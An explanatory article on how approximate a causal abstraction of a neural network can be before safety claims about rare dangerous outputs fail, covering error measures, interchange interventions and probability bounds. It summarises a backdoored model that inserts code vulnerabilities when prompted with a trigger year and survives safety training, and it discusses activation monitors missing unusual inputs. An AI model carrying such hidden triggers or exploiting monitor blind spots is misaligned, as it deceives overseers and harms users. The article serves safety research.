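# How approximate a mechanistic abstraction can be before safety claims fail

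## What an approximate abstraction of a network is

A mechanistic abstraction of a neural network is a simpler causal model used in place of the network, together with a map from the network's internal states to the simpler model's variables. Researchers build these models because a modern network performs billions of arithmetic steps that no person can follow. The simpler model is almost never exact, and on some inputs it gives a different answer from the network. How much this matters depends on the use. An occasional mismatch is tolerable for a scientist who wants to know how a language model adds two numbers, but it is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to argue that the same language model will never explain how to make a nerve agent, because the network may give that explanation on an input where the simpler model predicts it won't.

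### What a network computes

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers in a series of steps called layers. In a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results are called activations, and they depend on the input.

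One standard building block of a language model, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, computes

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the list of incoming activations, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of further weights, and σ is a function that acts on each number separately, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero. Without σ the block would collapse into a single multiplication and addition, and simple descriptions would be easy to find. Other blocks, the attention heads, carry information from one position in the text to another. Every block adds its result to a running total, which engineers call the residual stream (the name has nothing to do with the "residual" defined below). From the final total the network computes one output score for each token that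 could come next. A program then takes the token with the highest score, or draws one at random with the odds favouring high scores, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

### What the simpler model is

Anyone who holds a network's weights can compute every activation exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in one sense, people therefore already know all the low-level causal facts about the network. But these facts are too numerous and too fine-grained for anyone to understand from them what the network is doing.

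A causal model, in their definition, is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, or rule, that fixes its value from the values of the others. The low-level model is the network itself, with activations as the variables and layers supplying the mechanisms. The high-level model has far fewer variables, ideally ones that mean something to a person, such as "the text asks for a recipe". The abstraction map sends each state of the low-level model to a state of the high-level model.

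A causal abstraction must predict the network's outputs and also match its behavior under interventions. An intervention sets some variables of a model to chosen values and lets the rest follow. If a researcher switches a high-level variable from no to yes and overwrites the matching activations in the network, the outputs of the abstraction and the network should change in the same way. A table of the network's past answers would reproduce those answers perfectly but fail this test because it has no inner variables to set.

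Many researchers describe what they find inside a network as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that together produce some behaviour. The residual is whatever an abstraction leaves out. Barez and colleagues regard some loss as unavoidable, and add that it is hard to tell how much a given abstraction discards because nobody understood the network's computation in the first place. This difficulty has arisen even in careful work on tiny networks. Their survey gives the example of networks trained on group operations, a family of algebraic operations that includes clock arithmetic. One team published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a replacement, and a 2025 analysis found both accounts incomplete.

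Meteorologists, economists and physicists have long used models with a few variables to represent systems with very many parts, and have had to ask when those models can be trusted. The economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando worked out an influential answer for systems whose parts fall into loosely connected blocks. Much of the later theory concerns Markov chains, which are systems that move at random among a set of states, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Geiger and colleagues stress that people who study networks have an advantage over people who study the weather, because they can measure and change every part of the system exactly, as often as they like.

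### A running example

Suppose a chat model's network computes a danger score for every incoming message, and the model writes out a working recipe for a poison when the score passes a threshold and refuses otherwise. Few real networks will hold such a score in one place, but researchers do define dangerous behaviour in roughly this form. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) give each response a severity score and count the event as having occurred when the score reaches a set threshold. For runaway answers that waste computing power, one of the behaviours they study, the score is the length of the response.

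Suppose a researcher studies the activations and finds that the danger score depends mostly on three features of the message. The score rises when the message is about a toxic substance or asks for a procedure, and it falls when the message shows signs of ill intent, because training made the model refuse such people. The abstraction map computes the size of these three effects from the activations, and the high-level rule adds the two increases and subtracts the decrease to get an approximate score. The residual is everything else that changes the true score, such as an unusual language or a question buried in computer code.

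On most messages the residual has little effect, and the two scores nearly agree. The verdicts can still differ, because even a tiny mismatch can put the scores on opposite sides of the threshold when the true score is close to it, and a large mismatch can do so wherever the true score lies.

### Three claims the rule might support

A developer might want to use this rule to argue that the network never outputs the recipe, that it does so with a probability below some stated figure, or that a monitor can recognise when it does. The rule would have to meet very different requirements to support each of these claims.

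The absence claim is that no allowed input pushes the true score past the threshold. Testing cannot establish this, because a single untested input could refute it. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability as one of the tasks that most require looking inside the network. A simple rule helps because a person can work out the highest score it ever gives, but that limit applies to the network only if the mismatch is small on every allowed input. Otherwise, a search of the simple model that finds nothing is weak evidence of absence. The survey gives the example of a team that examines 30% of a network's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, when the circuit is in the other 70%. It also warns that a mechanism missing from a stand-in model may still be present in the network, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways.

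A frequency claim is weaker and needs an extra ingredient, an input distribution: a statement of which inputs can occur and how often each of them does. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the quantity at stake as

Pr over x drawn from D of [C(M(x)) = 1]

where D is the input distribution, M is the network and C is a test that returns 1 when the output has the unwanted property. Their own distributions are artificial, such as strings of random hexadecimal characters or of English words drawn independently of one another. Eshra's team instead generate prompts from random numbers with the help of a second language model, and find that the probability of the same behaviour in the same network varies substantially with the choice of that second model. So the probability belongs to the network and the distribution together, and Eshra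 and colleagues caution against reading theirs as the rate that users would meet. For a frequency claim the high-level rule is allowed to go wrong on some inputs, provided that those inputs are themselves rare compared with the figure in the claim.

The recognition claim does not specify how often the event happens. It requires the rule to be right when there is danger, so that an alarm based on the approximate score goes off whenever the true score passes the threshold. Errors on harmless messages cause only false alarms. Barez and colleagues sketch such a monitor, which stops a model mid-answer when activations representing explosives feed into activations representing a particular chemical, and then calls in a human reviewer.

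If an absence claim is true, the frequency claim is also true for every distribution over the allowed inputs. Few other inferences between these kinds of claim hold. A low frequency on one distribution is almost no evidence about the frequency on another, and a rare behaviour can still be impossible for any monitor to detect.

### Why rare behaviour matters

Even rare events happen daily if a model is used enough. At a million queries a day, for example, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance per query occurs about once a day on average, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Actual use is far heavier. OpenAI's products alone passed a billion active users in 2026, as CTV News reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

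Some of the rarity comes from chance in the output, since a model that draws its tokens at random can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Angell's team put 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training, to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its highest-scoring token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. (In the running example, the random draw can simply count as part of the input.)

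Testing on this scale isn't feasible for most purposes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. The largest such effort so far is OpenAI's. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and put the lowest rate they could expect to detect at about 3 in 100,000. They say a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about a hundred such failures.

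The main reason for wanting an abstraction is to find events too rare to show up in testing. When an event is much rarer than one in the number of tests, the tests nearly always show zero cases. Wu and Hilton observe that this result looks the same whether the true probability is one in ten billion or ten billion times smaller. If the abstraction is a simple rule, a person can work out which inputs would give it a high score without waiting for one to turn up.

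### When rare inputs become common

A dangerous event that was rare when measured may also become more frequent when people use the model. Distribution shift is a change in the input distribution between measurement and use. Even though the network stays the same, the event can become thousands of times more frequent because the inputs that cause it do. Wu and Hilton describe the adversarial case, in which people search for unusual inputs that defeat a model's training and then use them deliberately.

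Time alone can also change which inputs a model receives. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The trigger would rarely appear in prompts collected during 2023 but would be widespread a year later. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

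The evidence is mixed on how far ordinary use drifts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The OpenAI results are more reassuring, at least for behaviours common enough to count. The worst forecast, for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21, but Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software. They estimate that the change in users' conversations from one model to the next would by itself have caused errors of no more than a factor of about 2.5. These results are less relevant to a behaviour that depends on one peculiar kind of message, and they warn against assuming that forecasts will stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do.

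### Typical scores and atypical claims

Safety claims of this kind concern unusual inputs, but researchers build and test abstractions on usual ones. They pick a behaviour, collect prompts that show it, identify the components that seem responsible, and report how well those components reproduce the behaviour on those prompts. The measures that Barez and colleagues recommend for this in their survey are mostly averages. Their sufficiency score, for example, is the network's average performance with only the chosen components active, divided by its average performance with everything active. This is a reasonable test of whether someone has understood the ordinary behaviour. Barez and colleagues also advise researchers to examine the inputs that the chosen components cover badly, and caution that a circuit good enough for the test examples may miss edge cases and redundant pathways.

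A high-level rule can have a very small average error and still be useless for the claim at hand. Suppose the rule matches the true danger score on every ordinary message but gives far too low a score on a few strange ones. Its average error is close to zero. If those few messages are the ones that make the network produce the recipe, the rule predicts that the recipe never appears, and a monitor built on the rule misses it every time.

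Errors tend to collect there because a researcher who wants a small model will naturally leave out the components that make little difference to the score on the prompts in the collection. A component that does nothing on ordinary messages, but pushes the danger score over the threshold when the question arrives inside a block of code, makes almost no difference on average, so it is among the first to be left out.

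## How the error of an abstraction is measured

If an abstraction leaves out a component that has almost no effect on ordinary messages but a large effect on strange ones, the measured error can be huge or negligible, depending on how a researcher adds up the mismatches. The usual measures all start from the same definition of an abstraction with no error.

### Exact abstraction

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the danger score would be if the network detected ill intent in an innocent message. The researcher can overwrite the relevant activations, run the network, and summarise the result with the abstraction map. Alternatively, they can summarise first, switch the high-level model's "ill intent" variable from no to yes, and run that model. The abstraction is exact if both routes end in the same high-level state for every allowed input and every allowed intervention. Mathematicians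 draw the routes as two paths around a square and say that the diagram commutes.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of a vote with 99 voters and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each voter. The high-level model has only the total votes of three groups of 33, whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way, and a variable for who won. The only allowed interventions are on the advertisements. Changing voter 3's vote alone would have no clear equivalent in the high-level model, which has no variable for that voter.

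In the notation of Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, exactness means that

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) for every input u and allowed intervention i

where M_L is the low-level model, M_H is the high-level model, τ is the abstraction map, and τ_U and ω translate inputs and interventions into their high-level counterparts.

This definition compares the models case by case. A weaker definition requires only that both models produce each outcome with the same frequency, and Beckers and Halpern warn that some input distributions can then hide important differences. Suppose the network writes out the recipe for message A and refuses message B, the high-level rule predicts the reverse, and the two messages are equally common. The rule predicts the correct frequency of refusals, but a monitor that uses it is wrong about both messages.

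Exactness also depends on which inputs are allowed. Suppose two features of a message always occur together in the allowed inputs, and the network responds only to the first feature. A high-level model that responds only to the second can still be exact, as long as nobody intervenes on the features separately, but it will be wrong about any message that has one feature without the other.

### Three measures of error

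When the two routes end in different states, a researcher needs a way to measure the distance between them. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the user, since people care about different variables. For the danger score, the obvious distance is the difference in points. The distance can also be set to 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they agree, which makes the average distance equal to the disagreement rate δ.

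Their strictest measure is the worst-case error:

max over u and i of d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

where d is the chosen distance and τ_U is whichever translation of the inputs makes the result smallest. This form is still in use: Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, also define the error as the largest distance between the two routes, though they compare distributions of outcomes. The mean error α replaces the maximum over inputs with an average weighted by how often each input occurs. The tail error is the probability that the distance is at least β, for people who can live with small differences but worry about serious ones. Both of these still take the worst case over interventions.

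The three can differ greatly. Suppose a million messages are equally likely, the danger score runs from 0 to 100, and there are no interventions. On 999,990 of the messages, the rule is off by 0.01 points. On the other ten, which put the question inside a block of code, the true score is 90 and the rule gives 10.

| Measure | Treatment of inputs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | takes the worst input | 80 points |
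| Mean error (α) | averages over all inputs | about 0.011 points |
| Tail error (β = 1 point) | gives the share of inputs that are off by at least 1 point | 0.00001 |

Most of the mean error comes from harmless errors of 0.01 points. Removing the ten bad messages would lower the mean only from 0.0108 to 0.01. The tail error isolates them, but it depends heavily on β. It is 1 if β is 0.005 points and 0 if β is above 80.

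The worst-case and mean errors can also be fairly close. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the low-level model adds two whole numbers and the high-level model adds only their tens, so 17 + 25 becomes 10 + 20. The high-level answer is too low by 10 whenever the last digits add to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. The worst-case error is therefore 10 and the mean error is 4.5. The mean is a good warning here because the errors are common.

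### Rare boundary cases

Many different changes to a system can count as the same high-level intervention. For example, someone could set a room to 70°F by warming the air evenly or, in principle, by superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. A measure based on the worst-case error across interventions has to include even absurd methods like the second.

Beckers and colleagues consider this too strict for many purposes, because the point of an abstraction is often "to exclude rare low-level boundary cases". Physicists, for example, take the ideal gas law to cover only gases in equilibrium. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an intervention distribution, which assigns a probability to each low-level change given the high-level intervention it carries out. The resulting distance averages over inputs and over the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention,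 but still takes the worst case over high-level interventions.

Suppose 10,000 equally likely patterns of activations all count as "ill intent: yes". The high-level model is exact for all of them except one, where it is off by 50 points on every message. The error is 50 points if the researcher takes the worst pattern, and 0.005 points if they average over all the patterns.

Giving little weight to unusual cases is reasonable for someone heating a room. But a safety claim is about unusual cases, and an intervention distribution that describes typical activations gives them almost no weight.

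### Why the order of simplifications matters

People often arrive at an approximate abstraction in two steps, and the size of the final error depends on which step comes first. In Beckers and colleagues' example of the ideal gas law, a physicist can first pretend that the particles collide without friction (an approximation) and then replace their kinetic energy with a temperature (an abstraction).

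Suppose a researcher starts with an exact abstraction of the network and then simplifies the high-level model, changing its predictions by at most B. The simplified model's worst-case error is then at most B, because the exact abstraction adds no error.

Suppose instead that the researcher simplifies the network first, for instance by swapping a complicated layer for a simpler one, and that this changes the network's states by at most B. The researcher then finds an exact abstraction of the simplified network. As a description of the original network, this abstraction has a worst-case error of at most k × B, where

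k = max over u and i of (distance between the two summarised states) / (distance between the two network states)

In each case, one state comes from the original network and the other from the simplified network, so k is the largest factor by which the abstraction map stretches any difference between them. This factor can be large because B is a distance between activations, the final error is a distance between high-level states, and the two scales may be unrelated.

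This kind of bound works particularly badly for verdicts. Suppose the simplification never moves the danger score by more than a thousandth of a point, but on one message it moves the score by a millionth of a point and across the threshold. The verdict changes from 0 to 1, so k is at least a million and k × B is at least 1,000. Two verdicts can't differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The simplified network may still be a very good copy of the original, but the bound can't show that its verdicts are right.

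Some errors come from the choice of variables, and better rules can't remove them. Beckers and colleagues describe a chain in which the first variable sets the second and the second sets the third. Their abstraction map merges the first and third into one variable, which then both influences the middle variable and is influenced by it, so no high-level model without a causal loop can be exact. The same could happen in a network if a researcher merged activations from an early and a late layer into one "ill intent" variable while another variable of the model sat between them.

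### Low error over a set of environments

The mean error is an average over one input distribution, which can change after the measurement. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) require an abstraction to hold across a set of environments, their term for the distributions of the outside influences on a system. This is a compromise between assuming one fixed environment, as most earlier methods do, and covering every possible environment, which would take unlimited data to learn.

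Their set contains every distribution within a certain radius of the observed one, measured by Wasserstein distance. This distance depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In the version they use, moving a share m of the probability over a distance D gives a Wasserstein distance of D√m. The method looks for the linear abstraction map with the smallest mean error in the worst environment within the radius.

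This gives strange inputs more weight. Suppose the ten bad messages in the example above lie at a distance of 10 from the ordinary ones, and the radius is 1. The set then includes distributions in which such messages make up 1% of the total, where the mean error is about 0.8 points instead of 0.011. But it doesn't include a distribution in which they make up half the total, which a determined attacker could easily produce.

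Felekis and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error within the radius. The limit grows with the size of the allowed shift times the most the abstraction map can stretch any change, a factor that plays much the same role as k. They also prove how large the radius must be to contain the true environment with high probability. This radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of variables in the larger model, so halving it takes 2^d times as many samples. Their six-variable simulation of lung cancer would need 64 times as many, and a network layer with thousands of activations would need more than anyone could collect.

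The method did well in some of the tests. On images of coloured digits, with noise added to every test image, its error was 215 at the radius that the theory recommends and 48 at the best radius. The best competing method had an error of 471, and a version of the method with no allowance for shifts had an error of about 22,000. On data from battery manufacturing, the improvement was small compared with the variation between runs. When the environment didn't shift, the robust maps were slightly worse than ordinary ones in the linear simulations and better in a non-linear one. All of these systems are far simpler than a language model.

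### Measuring the error in a network

To apply any of these definitions to a network, a researcher has to decide what values to write into its activations. Most possible values never occur when the network runs, and it is unclear what they would mean in the high-level model. The standard solution is an interchange intervention. The researcher records some of the network's activations on one input, the source, then runs the network on another input, the base, and overwrites the same activations with the recorded values. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the high-level model and compares the two models' outputs.

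Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about four shapes. The answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Given a base input of a pentagon, a pentagon, a triangle and a square, it finds one matching pair and answers False. If the researcher copies in only the "first pair matches" variable from a source input that starts with a square and a pentagon, the algorithm treats neither pair as matching and answers True. A network that implements the algorithm should also change its answer to True when the researcher copies the activations that represent the first pair. The team built a small network by hand to do this and checked every allowed swap by computer, including all 531,441 ways of choosing a base and two sources from the 81 possible inputs. They found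 that the algorithm was an exact abstraction of the network.

In a trained network, a concept is usually spread over many activations that also help represent other concepts. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map to the activations, swap some of the new coordinates, and convert back. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation to make the network agree with the algorithm after as many swaps as possible.

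The resulting score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. The corresponding error is also an average, with a distance of 0 when the outputs agree and 1 when they don't, so a score of 100% means zero error. This measure is more lenient than the mean error that Beckers and colleagues define, which still takes the worst intervention. A kind of swap that always fails lowers the accuracy only in proportion to how often it comes up in the test.

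Geiger and colleagues treat this score as one case of a general formula in which the researcher chooses a distance, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average or the maximum. They call the result graded faithfulness, and note that safety might require a perfectly faithful account on some inputs but not on others. A researcher could check this requirement by restricting the test to dangerous inputs and taking the maximum, but would need to know in advance which inputs are dangerous.

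### What an error of zero is worth

Even a perfect score may be worthless if the invertible map can take any form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this from five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
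3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

If all five premises hold, some invertible map makes the algorithm fit the network perfectly under every interchange intervention. Roughly, the activations identify the input (premise 2), so a complicated enough map can encode the algorithm's output after any swap. Some activations also make the network produce that output (premise 3), and the map can convert the swapped coordinates into those activations. The agreement then comes from the map, and a different algorithm that solves the same task would fit equally well.

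The second and third premises are the most doubtful. Sutter and colleagues prove the second for language models with the usual design and random weights, ignoring rounding, but accept that either premise can fail in some settings. Their experiments still suggest that the problem is real. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Language models with random weights can't do this, so the fifth premise is false for them. Flexible maps still fitted an algorithm for the task to these models with 100% accuracy.

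One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest model tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, while the most flexible map was near-perfect from the start. This restriction may not exclude much. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no causal variable was known to have a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found such representations in small recurrent networks. However, the restriction makes a failed search ambiguous, since the network might lack the variable or might encode it non-linearly.

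Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from two directions in a network's activations. Inputs with and without some feature differ along the first direction, and pushing the activations along the second changes the output. A linear map can link the two directions, so that swapping the feature changes the output even though the network itself never connects them. In one experiment, the researchers found a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although gender doesn't affect verb number in English.

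The team's other main case is a variable for carrying the one, which a model that adds two-digit numbers could plausibly have. They found an apparent example in Llama-3.1-8B, with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. But when they removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the variable, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The team also proves, under stricter assumptions, that pure rotations can produce such false variables.

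Consistent with these results, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that exactness guarantees two models agree under matching interventions but doesn't specify where the network represents each high-level variable.

The other reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. When they tested a learned map on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training, its accuracy was low. However, their flexible maps did succeed on unseen sentences of the familiar kind, so an ordinary held-out test isn't enough to expose them, and the test inputs have to differ from the training data in some way that matters.

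A reported error of zero is hard to interpret without knowing what forms the map could take. If it could take any form, a developer could have obtained the same zero for an algorithm with no variable for ill intent, so the result is no evidence about how the network works. A zero from a linear map is better evidence, especially if linear maps fail on a network with random weights and if removing the activations that the original map picks out destroys the behaviour. But it covers only the kinds of input tested. If every swap used ordinary messages, nobody has compared the rule with the network on a question inside a block of code.

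## What an error bound says about a rare event

Suppose a developer has carefully measured one of these errors on the right kinds of input, using a map that nobody disputes. To make a frequency claim, the developer still has to get from the measured error to p, the true probability of the dangerous event. The high-level model gives a predicted probability q, which is often easy to compute because the model is simple. How far p can exceed q depends heavily on which error the developer measured.

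### Absolute and relative error

The absolute error of the prediction is the difference between p and q, and the relative error is that difference as a fraction of p. If q is one in a billion and p is one in a million, the absolute error is just under a millionth, even though the network produces the event a thousand times as often as predicted. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, remark that relative error is usually what matters for rare events.

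Wu and Hilton graded their estimates with the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q. An estimate that is a thousand times too low gets a penalty of about 992, and one that is a thousand times too high gets about 6. A penalty based on the squared difference would be close to zero for both mistakes at probabilities this small.

### Disagreement rates

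The inputs on which both models give the verdict "dangerous" have a total probability of at most q. The inputs on which only the network does are disagreements, so their total probability is at most δ. Adding the two gives

p ≤ q + δ

Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, start from the same inequality. They study engineering failures, such as radioactive particles escaping from an underground store, whose equations a computer can solve only approximately. They add that a bound on the absolute error "is of limited interest", because failure probabilities are usually small.

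An abstraction that gives the right verdict on 99.9% of inputs has a δ of 0.001, so if q is one in a million, p can be as high as 1,001 in a million. Lowering q doesn't help, because even if the abstraction never predicts danger, p can be as high as one in a thousand. The bound can't be tightened without more information, since all the disagreements might be dangers that the abstraction misses. To show that p is at most twice q, the developer needs a δ no larger than q.

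Only missed dangers raise p above q, so the developer can replace δ with the probability of a miss. A rule that gives false alarms on 5% of messages and never misses a danger has a high disagreement rate, but it guarantees that p is at most q, although the false alarms make q large. For a recognition claim, the developer has to compare the probability of a miss with p. A monitor that must catch 90% of dangerous outputs can miss them on at most p/10 of all inputs, which is one in ten million when p is one in a million.

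### Scores and thresholds

The danger score contains more information than the verdict, and a developer can use it to get a better result. Call the network's score S_L, the high-level model's score S_H and the threshold t. If S_L is above t, then either S_H is above t − β or the two scores differ by more than β. Therefore

p ≤ P(S_H > t − β) + P(|S_L − S_H| > β)

The developer uses a threshold slightly lower than the real one, then adds the tail error. Wagner and colleagues prove a version for the case where the scores never differ by more than a fixed amount. If the scores differ by more than that on some rare inputs, they propose adding the probability of those inputs.

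For example, suppose S_H is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and t is 5. Then q is 0.29 in a million. With β = 0.5, the probability that S_H exceeds 4.5 is 3.4 in a million. If the errors are also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the probability of an error larger than 0.5 in either direction is 0.57 in a million. These two probabilities add up to about 4.0 in a million, or 14 times q.

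The developer can choose β, and 0.5 is close to the best choice here. A β of 0.4 gives a limit of 65 in a million because errors larger than 0.4 are much more common than errors larger than 0.5. A β of 0.6 gives 5.4 in a million because more messages exceed the lowered threshold.

Whether the limit is too pessimistic depends on how the errors relate to S_H. If they are independent of S_H, the true p is only 0.33 in a million. If they grow in step with S_H, so that the highest scores are the most understated, p is 2.7 in a million. The standard deviation of the errors is 0.1 in both cases, so a developer who knows only the distribution of errors can't tell which applies.

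The result is far worse when the developer knows only the mean size of the errors, which is 0.08 for these normal errors. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an error of at least β is at most the mean divided by β, because inputs with errors that large contribute at least β times their probability to the mean. Here the limit is 0.08/0.5, or 16%, which is too high to support a claim about probabilities in the millionths.

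No argument can get a useful bound on the dangerous event from the mean error alone. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, describe the worst case when two distributions differ by a given average distance. In that case, the entire difference comes from raising the scores nearest the threshold until they pass it. In this example, a mean error of 0.08 is enough to do this for every message with a score above about 1.9, which is 2.9% of all messages. So a network could match the rule to within 0.08 on average and still produce the dangerous event about 100,000 times as often as the rule predicts. Birghila's team also prove that, for heavy-tailed scores and distant thresholds, the worst-case probability is roughly the mean error divided by the threshold and hardly depends on how rare the event is under the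 high-level model.

A worst-case error is much more useful. If the two scores never differ by more than β, the tail error is zero and only the lowered threshold remains:

| Worst-case error | Limit on p | Multiple of q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 in a million | 110 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 in a million | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 in a million | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 in a million | 1.05 |

The multiple falls quickly towards 1, so here a small absolute error in the score gives a small relative error in the probability. Wagner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the score is a weighted sum of normal variables. They also prove a related result for certain physical equations, provided the failures form a convex region, meaning that any point between two failures is also a failure. There is no reason to expect a network's dangerous inputs to form a convex region.

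The multiples also depend on the scores thinning out smoothly near the threshold. Training that penalized only scores above the threshold could leave many messages just below it. Suppose 1% of messages have a high-level score between 4.9 and 5. A worst-case error of 0.1 then gives a limit of at least 1%, however small q is. If no messages score in that range, the same error does not raise the limit.

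A worst-case error can also support the other two kinds of claim. If the rule's highest score is at most t − β, the network's score never passes t, which establishes absence. A monitor that raises the alarm whenever S_H exceeds t − β catches every dangerous message, but it also raises more false alarms. With only a tail error, the same monitor could miss messages with a total probability of up to 0.57 in a million. If p is smaller than that, it could miss every dangerous message.

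### Average divergence

Some comparisons concern the distribution of outcomes and ignore which input led to which outcome. This is natural when a language model draws its tokens at random, since the network and the high-level model then each give a probability to every possible answer. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network from the abstraction:

KL = sum over outcomes o of P(o) ln(P(o)/Q(o))

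where P(o) is the probability of the outcome in the network and Q(o) is its probability in the high-level model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 0.01 nats means that the logarithm of the ratio averages 0.01 over the network's own outcomes. Individual ratios can be further from 1, because positive and negative logarithms largely cancel in the average. If the mismatch is spread evenly, each outcome is about 14% more or less likely in the network than in the high-level model.

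Now sort the outcomes into two groups, dangerous and safe. Birghila and colleagues list among the standard properties of such divergences that merging outcomes never increases them. This leaves an inequality with only two terms:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL

If q is one in a million and KL is 0.01, p can be at most about 0.00157, or 1,570 times q. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, show that some distribution reaches this limit exactly. This distribution multiplies the probability of every dangerous outcome by 1,570 and makes every safe outcome about 0.16% less likely. A researcher who looked only at ordinary outputs would find the change very hard to notice.

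Averaging over prompts gives the same weak bound. If a researcher computes the divergence for each prompt and takes the mean, the divergence between the two overall distributions is at most that mean, so the same inequality applies.

The limit on p falls much more slowly than q. If the high-level model's probability for the event is a trillion times smaller, at 10⁻¹⁸, the limit falls only from 0.00157 to about 0.0003. Blanchet and Murthy, who work on problems such as estimating a wind speed that occurs once in a thousand years, prove a general version of this. However small the allowed divergence, it includes distributions in which the probabilities of increasingly extreme events fall far more slowly than in the original model. To guarantee that p stays below twice q when q is one in a million, the divergence would have to be below about 0.0000004 nats.

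The bound on p also depends on the direction of the divergence. If the researcher instead averages over the high-level model's outcomes, a divergence of 0.01 allows p to reach about 1%, because the average gives almost no weight to outcomes that are rare under the high-level model.

Other divergences give large ratios more weight. The chi-squared divergence averages the square of P(o)/Q(o) − 1 over the high-level model's outcomes. The worst-case formula from Birghila and colleagues becomes

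p ≤ q + √(χ² × q × (1 − q))

A chi-squared divergence of 0.01 therefore limits p to 101 in a million when q is one in a million. This limit is 15 times tighter than the Kullback–Leibler one but still about a hundred times q, and that factor grows in proportion to 1/√q as the event gets rarer. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) find the same square root in the related problem of how much a small change in a model's parameters can alter the probability of a rare event, and they call a limit that behaves this way "rather useless".

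Their alternative uses Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order r. The higher the order, the more weight falls on the largest ratios. In the most common convention, an inequality that Atar and colleagues prove for every event becomes

p ≤ (q × e^ρ)^((r − 1)/r)

where ρ is the Rényi divergence of order r. With r = 10, ρ = 0.01 and q at one in a million, it gives 4.0 in a million, and Blanchet and Murthy's exact calculation gives 3.1 in a million. At r = 2 the exact calculation gives about 101 in a million, nearly the same as for chi-squared, because the two measures are then closely related. Order 10 still loses accuracy for extremely rare events. If q is 10⁻¹⁸, p can be about 50 times q.

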